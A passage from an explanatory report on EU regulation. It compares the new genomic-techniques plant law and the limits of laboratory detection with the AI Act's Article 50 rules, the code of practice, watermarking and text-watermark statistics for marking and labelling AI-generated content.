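The developer of an NGT-2 plant must still supply a method of analysis. If the developer can justify a claim that it is not feasible to identify the plant or measure its share of a product, the authorities can adapt the method's performance requirements. For food and feed, the EU reference laboratory will check the justification and publish its assessment. Some NGT-2 labels may therefore depend on paperwork even when the food contains plenty of DNA. In its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the European Commission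 expects authorities to use inspections and document checks for both classes, but laboratory tests only for NGT-2.

The law firm Osborne Clarke says the reform moves towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were made. That is largely true of food, but seed labelling still depends on how the plant was made, because a conventionally bred plant with identical DNA needs no label.

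### The dispute over choice and equal treatment

Farm and food businesses mostly welcomed the law. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports support from 30 organisations in the food supply chain. In Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, the farm lobby Copa and Cogeca calls it a "landmark decision". Supporters want crops that need fewer pesticides or cope better with a changing climate. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that edited crops such as drought-tolerant maize and disease-resistant potatoes are already on sale or in advanced development outside the EU.

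On labels, they argue that identical products should be treated alike. If two wheat plants have the same DNA, they should pose comparable risks, and a GMO label on only one would lead buyers to infer a difference that does not exist. This is a good reason not to require a separate safety assessment, but a weaker reason to withhold information, because the right to know, as Leone defended it, covers how food was made as well as what is in it. For instance, someone who objects to patents on edited seed has a reason to care about origin even if the bread is identical.

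Critics see the missing food label as a loss of choice. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), published on the day of the vote, accused Parliament of abolishing "minimum rights" for consumers, breeders and the food sector. The dispute has continued, and in October 2026 the campaign group GMWatch devoted *Review 606* to battles over deregulation in the EU and Britain.

Critics also argue that the law partly creates the testing problem, since the EU could require developers to supply tests. The laboratories' findings partly support them. Inspectors could look for many known edits if developers gave them a sequence, a reference sample and a working test. If a database showed that only one plant on the market had a particular change, a positive result would be good evidence, though not proof, of the sample's origin. But the law requires no test for NGT-1 plants and lets developers ask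 to keep secret the sequence that others would need to design one.

However, a test from the developer would not help where natural and edited plants have the same DNA, or where a foreign company has never applied for approval. A food label for NGT-1 plants could still rely on documents, and critics can point out that the EU already labels refined GM oil this way. But the NGT-1 label would depend more on honest records, because inspectors can usually check the oil's documents by testing the beans, while some edited crops would have no reliable test at any stage.

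### How far the limits of testing drove the reform

The limits of testing clearly helped start the reform. The Commission asked about them within months of the 2018 ruling, and the regulation cites the laboratories' findings as one reason the old law was hard to enforce. But it also cites evidence on safety, the burden of the authorisation procedure and the hope of useful new crops. Its stated reason for exempting NGT-1 plants from GMO law is that they are equivalent to conventional plants and have comparable risks.

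The boundary between NGT-1 and NGT-2 does not follow what laboratories can detect, which supports this account. Developers have used CRISPR to delete 4,000 or more nucleotides from maize, and a PCR test can identify the deletion. The plant could still qualify as NGT-1, which allows deletions of any length. A herbicide-tolerant rice plant with a one-letter edit could be indistinguishable from a natural mutant, but its herbicide tolerance would make it NGT-2.

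Microorganisms are also hard to test, but the regulation leaves them under the older GMO law because less is known about their safety. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, lists this among the reform's remaining limitations.

Undetectability and low risk are hard to separate completely as reasons for the exemption, because an edit identical to a natural mutation gives a test no way to prove its origin and gives people less reason to expect a new risk. Still, lawmakers kept GMO duties for some plants that are hard to test and removed them for others that are easy to test. Undetectability made the old rules harder to defend, but lawmakers' judgement about risk probably did more to decide which plants the new law exempts.

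## How the AI Act marks and labels AI-generated content

Some gene-edited plants contain nothing a laboratory could use to prove their origin. AI-generated pictures can avoid this problem because the company that runs the image generator can add a mark to every picture as the system produces it. Article 50 of the AI Act requires these marks, and it also requires labels for some content.

### From the image generator to the feed

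Suppose a hotel uses an AI image generator to make a realistic picture that shows its swimming pool at twice its real size, then posts the picture on social media as an advertisement.

The company that offers the generator under its own name is the provider, so it must mark the picture. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty falls on the provider of the finished system, not the developer of the underlying model, though one company often does both. The duty also covers free and open-source generators and those that foreign companies offer in the EU. The provider must also make available a tool that detects the mark, much as the developer of a GM crop must supply a test.

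The hotel is the deployer, because it decided to use AI and how to use it. The picture counts as a deepfake because it could mislead guests about a real place. The hotel must therefore label it by the time a viewer first sees it. The provider's mark does not replace the label, because viewers cannot see the mark without a tool. The employee who typed the prompt has no separate duty. If the hotel had ordered an advertisement from an agency and let it decide whether and how to use AI, the agency would be the deployer.

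The social media platform has no duty under Article 50 if it only distributes the picture. The Commission "strongly encourages" platforms to preserve marks and labels, whereas a mill that buys GM soybeans must pass the information on. Another law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures for doing so.

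Private users don't have to label anything either. If a guest makes and posts a fake picture of the pool for fun, Article 50 requires no label, although the provider must still mark the picture. The exemption covers only purely personal use, so an influencer who regularly earns money from such posts must label them. A deepfake from a private account can therefore lawfully appear in a feed without a label. The mark may then be the only sign of its origin, and it helps only if it survived the upload and somebody checks for it.

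### Where the line falls

Providers do not have to mark content when their system only helps with standard editing, or when it does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. In the European Commission's examples, a photographer can use AI to remove dust spots, sharpen a picture or blur a face without having the result marked. If AI removes a person and this changes what the picture means, the picture needs a mark.

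The test is largely whether an edit changes the meaning, so a small change can matter more than a large one. Colourising an entire black-and-white photograph is exempt, but replacing one face is not. An AI translation of an article needs no mark, while an AI summary does.

The exemption is harder to apply to everyday writing. It covers "minor stylistic polishing" but not rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning, and a chatbot asked to improve an email might do either. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, which a provider would have to automate for millions of outputs. Many providers may find it simpler to mark everything, which would put an AI mark on some lightly edited human work.

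Labels are required for a narrower range of content, as these examples based on the guidelines show:

| Content | Provider must mark it | Professional publisher must label it |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph with minor AI colour correction | No | No |
| AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Yes | No |
| AI-altered picture of two real footballers outside a stadium | Yes | Yes |
| AI summary of a news article about a town council | Yes | Yes, unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
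| AI-written fantasy novel | Yes | No |

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can qualify. This interpretation fits the law's purpose, because an invented eyewitness can deceive people as effectively as a fake celebrity can, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing". The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could reject it. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. Deployers must also consider whether children or other easily misled people are likely to see the content.

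Films, satire and other evidently creative works get a lighter rule. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor still needs a disclosure, but the studio can put it where it does not spoil the work, such as in the opening credits.

Text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The publisher can still omit the label if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The review must include at least fact-checking, so a spelling check is not enough. Any substantive AI change after the editor's approval cancels the exemption.

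This exemption resembles Fisher's view that people need not label chatbot text that they adopt as their own. The exemption is hard to police because a publisher that follows the EU's code of practice must describe its review procedure but does not have to document the review of each article. An inspector may therefore find no record of whether anyone checked a particular story.

### The code of practice

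Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but does not name a technique. A voluntary code supplies the details. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, research, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The first draft appeared on 17 December 2025, as Weil's *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports, and the final version on 10 June 2026.

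Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, conclude that no single technique is good enough for most content that can spread online. Providers who sign the code must therefore mark images, audio and video in two ways:

- **Signed metadata:** The provider attaches a record to the file stating that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and signs it cryptographically so that software can notice later changes. The record is easy to read and hard to forge, but it can get separated from the picture. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy.
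- **Watermark:** The provider builds an invisible pattern into the content itself. The pattern should survive compression, cropping and screenshots, so it can still identify the hotel's picture after the metadata has gone.

Both kinds of mark must work with a detection tool that the provider offers for free. Smaller providers may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free access. A provider that replaces its tool must make sure the new one can read old marks, and a provider that goes out of business must give its tool to the authorities.

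People can also remove marks deliberately. The code bars signatories from offering tools for this purpose but acknowledges that they cannot guarantee what others do.

The detection tools look for marks, so they cannot show that an unmarked picture is real. Other detectors look for traces that AI generation leaves in content. Bontcheva and colleagues judged these detectors too immature to meet the legal standard and made them optional.

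A journalist checking a suspicious picture may also need a separate detector for each provider's watermark. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could do this with a common way to send queries, a readable "signpost" in the content that points to the right detector, or one shared tool.

The code also sets no maximum error rate, only a goal of "low error rates". Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can test themselves against internal ones, so two providers could both report success after tests of very different difficulty. GM food inspectors at least have a fixed threshold of 0.9%.

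For labels, the code provides free EU icons based on the letters "AI". One adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a basic version leaves room for other information. Deployers may design their own equivalent, but viewers must be able to recognise it immediately without clicking. A deepfake video needs the icon at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people may join late or share a clip. Audio needs a short spoken notice or a similar audible signal.

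Much of this was already in the second draft, from March 2026. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes that draft as combining signed metadata with a watermark and proposing a possible common EU icon. The final code supplies icons that deployers can use immediately. The drafts left the meaning of key terms and exemptions to the Commission's guidelines, which came out in July, less than two weeks before the law applied.

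### How to detect a watermark in text

Plain text on a website or in a chat cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark. It exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A simple type of watermark shows the reason for a minimum length, though the code does not prescribe a particular design.

Before a language model chooses each word, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division changes from word to word. Where several words would fit, the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice this, but a detector with the key can count the green words.

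In text without the watermark, about half the words will be green by chance. For 200 words, that means 100 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of √50, or about 7.1. The detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual count is above average:

z = (green words − 100) / √50

If 140 words are green, z is 5.7. Chance alone would produce a count that high in only about one text in 130 million, so this is very strong evidence of the watermark. If someone then edits the text heavily and the count falls to 110, z drops to 1.4. About 9% of texts without a watermark would have at least 110 green words, so this result can't show whether the text is edited AI output or a person's own work.

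Length matters as much as the share of green words. If 35 of 50 words are green, the share is 70%, the same as 140 out of 200, but z is only 2.8. About one unmarked text in 300 would reach that score, so a university that used it as the cutoff for 30,000 short answers written by students would wrongly flag about 100 of them. In a text of 2,000 words, 1,100 green words give a z of 4.5, although the same 55% share proved nothing in the shorter text.

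These figures assume that each word's colour is independent of the others, so a text that repeats the same phrases can give a misleading score. The watermark is also weaker where the model has little choice of words, as when it quotes a law. Because text watermarks are less reliable, the code lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers. Teachers may not get access, which prevents some false accusations but also makes it harder for the public to check what they read.

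### Deadlines, fines and signatories

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but deployers got no extension for labels. If the hotel used an older generator in September, its picture might lawfully have had no mark, but the hotel still had to label it. Deepfakes made before August need neither a mark nor a label. Older AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label if someone first publishes it after 2 August, unless the editorial exemption applies.

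National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as many leading AI companies do. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000.

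The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, and some organisations signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include Amazon, Midjourney or xAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many small advertising agencies.

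Companies that have not signed the code must still show that their own methods comply with the law, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. When checking signatories, the authorities will concentrate on whether they follow the code. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law, but it can count in a company's favour when an authority sets a fine.

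### Evidence from generators, platforms and viewers

Before the law applied, most image generators did not mark their output adequately. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used systems. They found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 (38%) and adequate deepfake labelling in four (8%). They suggest that the figures are low partly because providers often want to offer customers images with no sign of AI.

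The survey provides a baseline but doesn't measure compliance, because no provider yet had a duty to mark anything. The labelling figure also reflects a strict reading of the law. Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for a visible notice inside the picture, whereas the final code also accepts an overlay that appears to be on the picture. The duty to label falls on whoever uses the generator professionally, so a system without a built-in label can be lawful. The 38% figure for marking is more informative, since marking is the provider's responsibility.

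Labels seem to play a very small part on platforms, judging by the restrictions they report. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms submit a statement of reasons to an EU database when they restrict content. Sekwenz found about 153 million statements in the "Synthetic Media" category between September 2023 and 28 April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions (which make content less visible) and 1.4 million, or about 0.9%, for labels.

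Sekwenz cautions that these figures do not measure how common synthetic media is, or show that platforms acted because the content was synthetic. One item can also lead to several statements. The figures also don't show how often platforms add labels without reporting them to the database. This may be common, because a plain label need not restrict anything. Meta's Facebook and Instagram account for almost 98% of the statements, so the data mostly reflect how one company fills in the form. The data are weak evidence that platforms prefer removal to labelling.

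Before the code was final, the AI Office tested several icon designs for the new labels in a number of EU countries. Bontcheva and colleagues report that people noticed all of the icons easily and that adding a word such as "modified" made them clearer, but they give no sample size or effect sizes. The tests also covered trust and whether people thought the content was authentic, but the reported results mostly concern whether people noticed and understood the icons.

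Under the code, the label indicates that content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy, but viewers may confuse the two. Sekwenz adds that people can exploit viewers' doubt by dismissing genuine recordings as AI-generated.

Labels can also be wrong. Sekwenz cites a study of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined were benign but had a warning, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had none. Those were health warnings, so the rates may not apply to AI labels. But a mistaken AI label could do more damage than an unnecessary health warning, because it gives viewers a reason to reject genuine evidence. Deployers who sign the code must correct wrong labels after a well-founded report, but many people may have seen the content by then.
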